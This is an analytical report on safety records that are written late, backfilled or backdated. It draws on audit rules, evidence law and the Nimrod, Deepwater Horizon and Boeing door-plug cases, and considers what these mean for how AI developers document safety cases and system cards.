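# Safety records written after the fact, and what they mean for the oversight of AI developers

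## What a safety record is for, and the ways it can come late

A safety record is any document that people offer as evidence that they examined or controlled a risk, such as test results, risk assessments, meeting minutes or maintenance logs. Regulators, auditors and courts seldom see dangerous work in progress, so they judge it largely by the records its operators keep. Those records are much weaker evidence if the operators wrote them afterwards, to justify a decision or satisfy an inspector. Aviation and accounting have long had this problem. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI developers publish their own safety documents and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to require them.

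A contemporaneous record is one that people make during the work it describes. Backfilling is writing a missing record later, and backdating is giving it an earlier date than the true one. Whether backfilling is honest depends on what the writer tells the reader about the date.

### Three uses of a record

The people doing the work use records to control the risk. An engineer who finds that a model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen writes it down so that colleagues can act on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the decisions that developers base on such test results: adding technical safeguards, restricting access, delaying release, and investigating further. The record has to exist before the decision, but nobody needs to prove its date, because an accurate record written in May helps an engineer in June as much as one written in March.

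Outsiders use records to find out what the developer did. The fullest official account of this use comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In the appendix to *AS 1215* (2004), its standard on audit files, the board reasons that a missing document casts doubt on whether the auditor did the work. California law already presumed that undocumented audit work had not happened, unless the auditor could show otherwise. The board proposed the same presumption, then dropped the wording after auditors objected but kept most of the substance. An auditor with a gap in the file must produce persuasive evidence of the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

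Outsiders can answer some questions by testing a model again, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. But another test can't show whether the developer tested the model before selling access to it, because that depends on the order of events.

Courts and regulators also use records to decide who is responsible after something goes wrong. The date of a record matters greatly here because they need to establish who knew what, and when. In US federal courts, Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a business record to stand in for live testimony only if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied its content, "at or near the time". The PCAOB prefers early records because memories fade, staff leave, and it is very difficult to reconstruct months later what people did. Someone writing late also usually knows how events turned out.

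Even a safety record written soon after an accident may be unreliable. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled inadmissible a statement that a train driver had given his railroad two days after a collision at a level crossing. The driver died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement in its own defence as an ordinary business record. Payrolls and bills of lading are trustworthy because a company needs them to run its business, but the primary utility of accident statements, the court wrote, "is in litigating, not in railroading". If routine record-keeping were enough, any company could routinely record its own version of its accidents and have those records admitted. The reader of a safety record therefore needs to know why the writer made it, as well as when.

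### The documents AI developers write

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A developer tests a new model in March to see whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and releases it on 10 April. Such a release involves four kinds of document, each due at a particular time.

The safety framework should exist before March. It is the developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments": if a model can meaningfully help novices make such weapons, then the developer will tighten security and control access.

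A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It covers one system, unlike a framework, which covers the whole company. It is meant to come before the decision to release. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically prepares one before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it.

The system card, also called a model card, is the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published on or close to the day of release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such cards the main way of disclosing this information. The incident report comes last and is an account, by the developer or someone else, of how an AI system caused harm.

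People disagree about when a safety case is due. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on the older field of safety engineering, where British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Engineers in that field start the document when they start the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the machine. The three write that aircraft are safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout development, not because the aircraft did not crash in testing. They criticize work on AI safety cases for mostly producing justifications after development. By their standard, a safety case that our developer starts in March is already late, because the team has by then chosen the training data and can no longer leave out the virology. They have a point, although a developer cannot fully know what a general model will be able to do until it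 has trained one. The developer could record the reasons for its training choices early, but would have to wait for much of the evidence about the finished model.

### Five cases that are easily confused

In June a user talks the model into giving instructions that it should have refused. The developer investigates, writes an incident report and adds a new test to its framework. All of this comes after the harm, and it is legitimate, because the developer is learning from what happened. Aviation inquiries work on the same principle. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, their sole objective is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame. US evidence law also protects later improvements. Wadsworth's *Forma Scientific v. Biosera and the Admissibility of Evidence* opens with the classic justification, using the example of a man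 who fences off a drop on his land after somebody falls down it. Treating the fence as an admission of negligence would penalize him for a sensible precaution. The modern version of this protection, Rule 407, is reprinted by Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts. It bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, but lets a court hear of them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The developer's new test becomes a problem only if somebody later presents it as a rule that was already in force in April, before the incident.

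Suppose next that the March tests were run properly, but the engineer who ran them kept only the raw output. In May she writes up the method and results, dates the document May, signs it, explains why it is late and attaches the output. This is an openly late record, and it is also legitimate. Medicine has a clear model for such records in CMS's *Update for Amendments, Corrections and Delayed Entries in Medical Documentation* (2012), the US Medicare agency's instructions to its claims reviewers. Reviewers must accept a delayed entry if the doctor has marked it as delayed, given its date and author, and left the original text readable. They must ignore an entry that breaks these rules, even if the claim then fails.

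Auditors follow a similar rule, with a deadline. They must finish the audit work before they release their report, and then have a short period to assemble the file. The 2004 standard allowed 45 days, which the PCAOB has since cut to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone who adds a page after the period ends, on the documentation completion date, must give the date, their name and the reason. The PCAOB still expects such pages to be of lower quality than those written at the time. Our engineer's May write-up deserves less weight for the same reason, and readers can tell this because she labelled it.

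The hardest case to judge is a document written to support a decision already made. Suppose the developer's executives promised customers the April date in February, and on 2 April they ask the safety team for a risk assessment. The team writes one that is correctly dated, precedes the release and may be true in every sentence, but no finding could have moved the release. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, observe that some safety documents help work get past an organisational block, such as a contractual requirement, so that it can start. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue more broadly that what organisations do in the name of managing safety is primarily a performance, which may also prevent some injuries. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only endorses a decision already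 made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

Whether the 2 April assessment is legitimate depends on how the developer presents it. Explaining a decision after making it is fine, and often useful, but presenting the explanation as the assessment the decision was based on is misleading. A developer that promises an assessment before release in its framework is promising one that the decision will be based on. An outsider could not tell the difference from the assessment's date, but might be able to from the February promise to customers, if they ever see it.

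Suppose a regulator asks in July for the March test notes. There are none, so an employee writes some and dates them 8 March. This is never legitimate, even if the tests took place and every number is right, because the regulator is relying on the notes having been written before anyone knew what would happen. Putting an undated page in the March folder is equally deceptive. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG did much the same when they created audit papers for British inspectors.

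Finally, somebody may write the conclusion before the work is done. In February an employee copies the assessment of the previous model, including the sentence that testing found no serious help with weapons, and signs it. The tests begin in March. Although this document is early rather than late, the employee, like whoever wrote the July notes, has vouched for something they had not seen. The sentence may turn out to be true by luck, in which case nobody notices, but otherwise somebody has to remember to change it. It is good practice to write a plan in February that names the tests and the pass mark, or a template with the result left blank, but it is not legitimate to sign a result before the tests are run. The PCAOB guards against a milder form of this when it warns auditors not to treat an initialled checklist as the only proof that they carried out a procedure.

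### The case for tidying up afterwards

Software engineering offers a respectable argument for rewriting documents after the fact. *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) starts from the observation that nobody designs software rationally, by deriving it step by step from a statement of what it must do. Clients do not know exactly what they want, and designers discover facts halfway through that force them to backtrack. Designers also have favourite ideas they want to try.

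Parnas and Clements nevertheless advised designers to follow the ideal process as closely as they can, and to write the documents it would have produced. Designers who find an error should correct it and everything that followed from it. When they change the design years later, the affected documents should be "faked to look as if the change had been the original design". Parnas and Clements defended this by analogy with mathematics. A mathematician's first proof is often tortuous, but mathematicians publish a later, simpler one because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how it was discovered.

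None of this justifies putting off the writing. In their scheme, the designer works out the design by writing the documents, and no decision counts until it is in them. The designer marks each missing fact where it should go and lists every rejected alternative, with the reasons. They are scathing about documentation written at the end of a project, because its writers have lived with the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted.

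The argument holds when the purpose is to explain a design. A programmer who inherits the system wants to understand it, and a history of wrong turns would get in the way. The comparison with mathematics works here because a reader can check a proof line by line without knowing who found it or when.

It fails when the reader wants to know what people knew and when. A judge can't tell from reading a document, however carefully, whether somebody ran a test in March. Suppose that after the June incident our developer adds a new safeguard and, following the advice exactly, rewrites its April risk assessment as if the safeguard had been there all along. The new version is clearer for an engineer who joins in July, but it gives a judge a false account of what the developer understood on 10 April. The list of rejected alternatives only partly solves this, because it preserves the reasons for a choice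 but not necessarily its date.

The developer can satisfy both readers by keeping the dated originals along with the tidy version. Audit rules come close to this. While the file is open, auditors may throw away superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, but they must keep anything that contradicts their final conclusions. After the file closes, they may not discard anything.

### Counting the cases

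Most of what anyone knows about late records comes from investigations, which follow an accident, a complaint or a tip-off. This can make false records seem much more common than they are. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 projects have records that were written late and passed off as contemporaneous. Careless record-keeping tends to go with other trouble, so investigators might reach one in five of those 50 but only one in a hundred of the rest. They would then open about 20 files and find false records in half of them, even though only one in twenty of all the projects has false records.

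Inquiries can also undercount false records, because inspectors miss the well-made ones. Inspections can even cause late writing, as when the regulator's request in July prompts an employee to write the March notes. A large number of damning inquiries could therefore mean that late writing is common in general, or only that it is common among the cases that get investigated, and the evidence has to distinguish between the two.

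## Why organisations put off writing the record

A safety record takes hours to write, and much of its value comes later, when somebody outside the organisation asks to see it. Often nobody asks, so an organisation can save time by waiting for a request and deciding then what to do about the missing record. People face this temptation in ordinary projects as well as ones that end in an inquiry, which is one reason to expect some late records among projects that nobody has investigated. A small model helps show when the temptation is strong.

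### The arithmetic of waiting

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. They are all in hours of staff time, with fines and lost business converted into hours.

Our developer finishes a test in March. Writing it up at once takes *c* = 100 hours and saves the team *v* = 10 hours of later confusion, for a net loss of 90 hours. If nobody writes it up, there is a probability *p* = 0.1 that a regulator or customer later asks for the record. The developer can then admit the gap and lose *M* = 600 hours to explanations, repeated tests and lost business. Or it can write the record late and pretend it was written at the time. That takes only *b* = 30 hours, because the document only has to look right, but there is a probability *q* = 0.2 that somebody detects the deception, which brings a penalty equivalent to *F* = 2,000 hours. On average, the developer loses 30 + 0.2 × 2,000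 = 430 hours by concealing the gap.

The developer takes the cheaper way out, so it writes on time only if

*c* − *v* < *p* × min(*M*, *b* + *qF*)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The right side is 0.1 × 430 = 43 hours, well below 90. The developer waits, and if the request comes it conceals. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the starting numbers | Net cost of writing now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheapest course |
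|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 43 | Wait, then conceal |
| Chance of detection (*q*) rises to 0.5 | 90 | 60 | Wait, then admit the gap |
| Chance of a request (*p*) rises to 0.25 | 90 | 107.5 | Write on time |
| Cost of admitting (*M*) falls to 400 | 90 | 40 | Wait, then admit the gap |

Better detection leads this developer to admit the gap rather than forge the record, but not to write the record on time. Admitting the gap loses it 600 hours, so with a one-in-ten chance of a request, it never expects to lose more than 60 hours by waiting, however large the penalty for forgery. A regulator who wants the record in March has to ask for records more often or raise the penalty for gaps. A higher penalty works only if forgeries are easy to catch. With *q* still at 0.2, raising *M* from 600 to 6,000 has no effect, because the developer would forge the record rather than admit the gap. A regulator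 who is lenient about confessed gaps will hear more confessions, but gives developers slightly less reason to write on time.

All of this can happen without anyone planning to lie. An engineer who would never forge a document can still compare 90 hours with 60 and put off writing the record. By July she may have left, and whoever opens the regulator's letter then has to choose between 430 hours and 600.

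Real people also differ from this calculating developer. Many would refuse to sign a false document. In the model their reluctance adds to *b*, and if it adds more than 170 hours, admission becomes the better choice. But the engineer spends her own time writing the record while the company bears any penalty, so she may put off a record that her employer would want. An early date is also sometimes worth money in itself, as it was to executives with backdated share options.

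### Cheaper drafting, cheaper forgery

AI drafting tools reduce the burden of writing on time. Suppose one cuts *c* from 100 hours to 30. The net burden falls to 20 hours, less than the 43 hours for waiting, so the developer now writes in March.

The same tool can also draft a false record. If it only saves labour, this makes little difference, since cutting *b* from 30 hours to 5 reduces the burden of waiting only from 43 hours to 40.5. The chance of detection, *q*, matters much more. If the tool also makes the forgery so consistent with the rest of the file that *q* falls to 0.05, the burden of waiting drops to 10.5 hours, and the developer goes back to writing the record late and concealing that. With these numbers, the developer switches when inspectors catch slightly fewer than one forgery in ten.

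Whether AI has this effect depends on how inspectors work. Inspectors who look for clumsy wording or missing detail will catch fewer forgeries, but those who compare a document with another company's data should do about as well as before, and they can use AI to make the comparison. The allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, make the risk of ready-made evidence less hypothetical.

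A record that somebody else drafts may also be worth less to the team. When British offshore oil companies first had to write safety cases in the 1990s, most hired contractors to calculate the risks. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), many later relied less on contractors, partly because their own specialists understood the company's operations better and were there to answer questions afterwards. If engineers learn about a risk by writing about it, a tool that writes the record for them lowers *v* as well as *c*.

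### When a written warning becomes evidence

In the model, a record has no further drawback for the organisation once it is filed, but in practice it may be used as evidence in court. A memo describing a hazard helps engineers fix it, and it also helps an injured customer prove that the company knew. The American rule that keeps evidence of later repairs out of negligence cases does not protect a warning written before the accident.

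The risk of a lawsuit can outweigh a strong incentive to write. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of a lawsuit in which the memo loses the developer an extra 1,000 hours. That raises the expected loss from writing by 50 hours, to a net 140. Waiting has an expected loss of 107.5 hours even when the chance of a request is one in four, so the developer is now better off not writing.

General Motors took 11 years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could disable the airbags. Several employees told Jenner & Block, the law firm that investigated the delay in 2014, that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The investigators could not find a lawyer who had given that instruction, or any document containing it. Employees had passed the instruction on to one another. For many meetings, nobody could later establish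 who had attended or what they had decided.

The company had also trained its staff in what to write. In a 2008 presentation, it told them to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Some of this advice is defensible, since an engineer who calls a part deadly before testing it may be wrong, and a court may read the remark years later without the context. But a colleague who skims a report about a part that "does not perform to design" could easily miss that the part might kill people.

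Silence did not keep General Motors out of legal trouble either. A company that has not recorded a hazard usually has no record of dealing with it. In 2013 the company's lawyers received an evaluation warning of punitive damages, because a plaintiff could argue convincingly that it had done essentially nothing about the problem for nine years.

Auditors have a duty to keep unfavourable papers, which also appears in the federal regulations published in the eCFR. That duty would do little to stop organisations from putting off writing the record, because a retention rule only covers notes that have already been written.

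### Procedures kept apart from the work

People may also put off records for reasons other than lack of time or fear of lawyers. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them to. Laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence all create such expectations. An organisation that meets them gains support and money whether or not the procedures do any good.

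General procedures often suit particular jobs badly. A compulsory curriculum may be wrong for some pupils, and safety inspectors may hold up urgent work. If managers enforced every procedure, they would slow the work down, and if they checked closely, they would expose how often staff ignored the procedures. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations avoid this conflict through what they called decoupling, keeping the procedures on paper while staff sort out the work informally.

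Decoupling helps to explain late records because an organisation gains legitimacy from having the document, even if it was written late. A customer who wants to see a risk assessment on file will accept one from June as readily as one from March, unless they look closely. Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to avoid looking closely, since inspecting people implies distrust of them. In the model, that means low values of both *p* and *q*.

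Meyer and Rowan did not regard all of this as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things go well, and Meyer and Rowan thought that displays of confidence might be the most reasonable way to encourage them. Their article presents a theory with examples and does not measure how many organisations behave this way. The theory predicts that decoupling should be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. For example, customers and governments can inspect a car much more easily than they can tell whether a school has educated someone.

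Safety work, like education, is hard to judge by its results, because a year without accidents may be due to good work or luck. Rae and Provan argue that organisations therefore offer evidence of safety activities, such as meetings, audits and forms, in place of evidence that people are safe. They don't think organisations could simply stop, because a company that couldn't convince its customers and regulators that it was doing enough about safety would be unable to carry on its main business.

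Activity of this kind can take over a safety department. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety to others, and had difficulty doing physical safety work. They often could not state an objective for their tasks. Staff in that position may produce a lot of paperwork on time that no one uses to control a risk. They also have little practical reason to object when a form comes late.

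Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a wider version of this pattern in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He wrote that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power asks why the practice keeps spreading when so many people complain about it. He argues that producing audit trails changes the people who produce them. Staff may know that a performance measure is crude, but after compiling it often enough they treat it as a fact and start producing similar trails for other parts of their work.

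Power does not think this is always bad. He borrows an example from health economics, where the cost of caring for a patient was only an idea until accountants found a way to record it and hospitals could act on it. In the same way, if our developer has to name the person who reviewed each dangerous-capability test, somebody may notice that nobody is reviewing the tests. Power's argument is also theoretical, but it is a useful correction to the view that paperwork always draws effort away from the work.

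### Why the duty to write often follows a disaster

Organisations have many reasons to put off records, and lawmakers often wait for an accident before requiring them. Barrell, then head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, made this observation in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin two years later. These and other accidents led to European rules on major industrial hazards, which Britain put into force in 1984 for sites on land but not for oil platforms.

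On 6 July 1988 a fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. The resulting regulations required the operator of every offshore installation in British waters to write a safety case. The onshore rules had only required companies to supply information, but offshore operators had to show that their safety management was adequate and that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 1995 they could not lawfully operate an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

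Operators were now certain to be asked for the document, and admitting they had none meant shutting down the platform. Barrell wrote that the regulations set submission dates early enough for the regulator and operator to talk "before irrevocable decisions are taken". Even so, after reviewing the first 13 safety cases for new designs, the Health and Safety Executive found that operators needed to better balance the amount of detail with the need to submit in time to fit the project.

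The regulations cost the industry about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Most managers in the 21 companies surveyed thought the regulations had improved safety management, although many complained about paperwork. One said the rules had "forced us to go back to first principles". In a separate survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. More than one in five wrongly believed the regulator wrote the safety cases, so the document was evidently remote from some workers' jobs.

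The figures on lives saved are weaker evidence. The Health and Safety Executive calculated that expected deaths on 13 installations would fall from 4 a year to 1.19 once the operators finished their planned improvements. It took the risk estimates from the operators' own safety cases, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Companies had also begun spending heavily on safety before the regulations existed, and the Executive acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the regulations. It was also evaluating its own rules.

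The American rules on audit records followed the Enron scandal. In October 2001 the energy company announced a large loss, and the Securities and Exchange Commission began investigating its accounts six days later. According to a federal indictment, partners at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, began destroying Enron documents wholesale the next day. Andersen was convicted, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), a report on a bill written in response to the scandal, concluded that no statute clearly obliged auditors to keep even their most basic working papers. One provision of existing law made it a crime to persuade somebody else to destroy documents, but not to destroy the same documents oneself.

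Congress made the bill part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed in July 2002. The act's text, as reprinted by the legal publisher CCH, allows up to 20 years in prison for knowingly falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation, and requires auditors to keep their working papers for five years. Another section required the PCAOB to write a standard under which auditors must prepare documents detailed enough to support their conclusions and keep them for at least seven years. The act thus raised the penalty for falsifying a record and made it more serious to admit that one was missing. It had a precedent in the main securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which Congress passed after the 1929 stock market crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*.

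New rules are easier to introduce after a disaster. Before one, a regulator has to justify a definite cost to industry for a benefit that nobody can see. Afterwards, an inquiry reads the files, finds the gaps and publishes them. But histories of regulation that start from famous accidents will find rules that followed accidents, and they may miss accidents that led to no new rules, as well as rules that regulators introduced without one.

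Votes in the US Congress suggest that disasters are less persuasive than these stories imply. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, studied the aftermath of five disasters, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) reports that he compared representatives' votes on 15 bills that followed the disasters with their votes on 380 environmental bills between 1973 and 2002. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to disasters. Those bills may have been more demanding than the others, so this does not prove that disasters made politicians less supportive. The result is consistent with the idea that a disaster can bring a bill to a vote without ensuring that it passes.

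Some rules have come before the harm they were meant to prevent. In the mid-1970s scientists warned that bacteria might escape from experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued containment rules for such work in 1976, before any known accident. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, in response to a 1974 warning about the ozone layer and seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In both cases regulators acted on researchers' description of a specific way the harm could happen. The safety case is a less clear example. It was introduced in British nuclear regulation long before Piper Alpha, but eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale. California and the European Union have required safety documents from AI developers without waiting for an AI disaster on the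 scale of Piper Alpha.

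## Safety documents written to support a decision already made

In September 2002 the British Ministry of Defence began requiring a safety case, a written argument that an aircraft is safe, for every military aircraft. The Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance plane, had entered service with the Royal Air Force in October 1969, so the decision to fly it came almost 33 years before the requirement. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

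### The Nimrod safety case

Leaking fuel in the bottom of the fuselage could reach pipes at about 400 degrees. Three design decisions created this danger, according to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct for hot air from the engines. British Aerospace extended the duct in about 1979 to supply a cooling unit, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Fuel that overflowed during refuelling could then collect near the hot duct. The compartment had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not enter it.

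BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems had to list the aircraft's hazards, assess each one and set out how to control it. It left 40% of them marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. It left Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company led the project team and QinetiQ to believe it had finished the job. The Review found that it deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained unresolved.

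QinetiQ and the project team could both have found this out by opening the reports. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, also approved it without reading the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

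That left the project team to classify the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, the hot duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227.

On its last flight, XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft. Eleven minutes later, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. The fire breached the pressure hull within a minute, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared a mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before reaching it.

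The team wrote the safety case after the design it was supposed to examine, but completed it 18 months before the fire. The inquiry's criticisms do not include backdating, and an inspector who checked only the dates would have found nothing wrong with the file.

### "Safe anyway"

The people who worked on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In Haddon-Cave's view, this assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

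Thirty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a fleet has a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular kind of fire. Its chance of getting through 30 years without such a loss is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%, and a fleet that did so would still face about a 40% chance of a loss in the next ten years. The Nimrod's record was also partly out of date. For most of its first 20 years the fleet lacked the permanent refuelling equipment, and from the late 1990s the air force flew it much harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, as the airframes aged.

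A safety case written this late had one advantage over an early one, because its writers could draw on three decades of maintenance experience, including a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York whose views Haddon-Cave shared, thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when the system was new. They advised starting from the hazards of the aircraft in use and looking for inadequate controls. This approach requires people who fly and repair the aircraft, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had any part in the Nimrod safety case, and very few there knew it existed.

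The writers had far fewer choices than the designers, though. In 1969 an engineer could have moved the duct by changing a drawing. By 2004 the alternatives to accepting the risk were to modify the aircraft, restrict how crews used it, or ground it, all of which would have been unwelcome. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes a defence logistics organisation whose main concern was reorganising itself and cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. Kelly calls a document written under this kind of pressure an "apologetic safety case". Its writer explains why a known flaw is acceptable, so that the developer does not have to consider an expensive redesign.

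Haddon-Cave found twelve faults in military safety cases generally. The documents were too long, obscurely written and too expensive for the risks involved, and they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely handed the writing to consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, and did not consult the people who flew and maintained it. Consultants padded some documents to justify their invoices and to add what Haddon-Cave called a "thud factor". For old aircraft, they searched decades of design papers and described the aircraft as designed, without accounting for wear. They wrote to comply with a rule and set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, rather than asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the procedure and not the substance, and the documents then went unused.

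Much of this was publicly known by the time the Nimrod work began. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard similar complaints about railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The government responded quickly to the Nimrod findings. In December 2009, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth told MPs that he would create a military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness and dealt with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has put the Review's list of faults in an appendix to the guide its inspectors use.

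### The Gulf of Mexico spill plans

BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico had a more basic flaw than the Nimrod safety case, because parts of it described a different sea.

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The federal regulator had approved BP's spill plan. The national commission appointed by President Obama reported in 2011 that BP had copied five pages of the plan from government websites without any visible effort to check that they applied to the Gulf. As a result, the plan listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters among the local wildlife. One of the experts it said BP would call on had died several years before BP submitted it. The plan also described three worst-case spills, the largest about nine times the size of the smallest, and analysed their effects on the shoreline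 in identical words.

Nobody could have carried out the response that BP described. BP had told the regulator that it could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The government later estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped and that skimming vessels collected about 3% of them, which comes to fewer than 2,000 barrels a day.

The plan still let BP drill, since a company could not operate in the Gulf without one. BP was not unusually careless for its industry. In June 2010, a House subcommittee compared BP's plan with those of four other large oil companies and found that three of those four also mentioned walruses.

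### The door plug with no record

At Boeing, by contrast, nobody wrote the record at all. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upwards. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), found that they were missing when Boeing delivered the new aircraft. The plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights before it came free.

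Boeing workers had removed the bolts and opened the plug during manufacture so that others could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record listing the parts removed and the work and inspections needed to put them back, but nobody created one. Workers closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector looked at it because there was no record requiring an inspection.

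The missing record also hampered the investigation. Boeing could not establish who had opened and closed the plug, and nobody the NTSB questioned said they knew. Investigators never found the bolts, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The most useful evidence was a photograph taken before delivery, which showed the closed plug with no bolts in three visible places. According to Good Morning America, only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had been trained to remove a plug and had done it before, and that worker was not on duty.

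Safety paperwork can serve a practical purpose, and the Nimrod case is not enough to conclude that most of it is for show. Boeing's removal record was part of the process for getting bolts put back into aircraft. If a worker had noticed the missing record a week after closing the plug and openly written it then, an inspector could still have looked for the bolts before delivery. After the plug blew out, a late record could only have helped to explain the accident.

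The workers do not seem to have been trying to deceive anyone. The NTSB found Boeing's instructions for removing parts unclear and hard to use, and its training inadequate. Staff had struggled to comply with the procedure for at least ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration had accepted Boeing's corrective measures, so for a decade its records showed that Boeing was fixing the problem, but the measures did not work.

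### Research on false assurance

Long before the spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke called documents like BP's plan "fantasy documents". In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he studied official plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and surviving a nuclear war. Organisations had almost no relevant experience of such events, so they based their plans on smaller or different emergencies they understood. Clarke thought the plans served mainly to persuade the public, and often the planners themselves, that somebody was in control. The term does not imply lying, since many of the planners believe what they write.

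Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for the wider problem of safety activities that reassure people without good reason. Their paper, *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, draws on historical cases to describe its features and causes. An activity can reassure people while giving them almost no information. Suppose that one aircraft type in ten has a fatal flaw, and that reviewers approve 95% of the sound types and 90% of the flawed ones. An approved type then has a 9.5% chance of having the flaw, barely below the original 10%. If the reviewers approved only 20% of the flawed types, the chance would fall to 2.3%. Anyone who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind of review took place. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod reports without reading them, so it would have approved them whatever BAE Systems had written.

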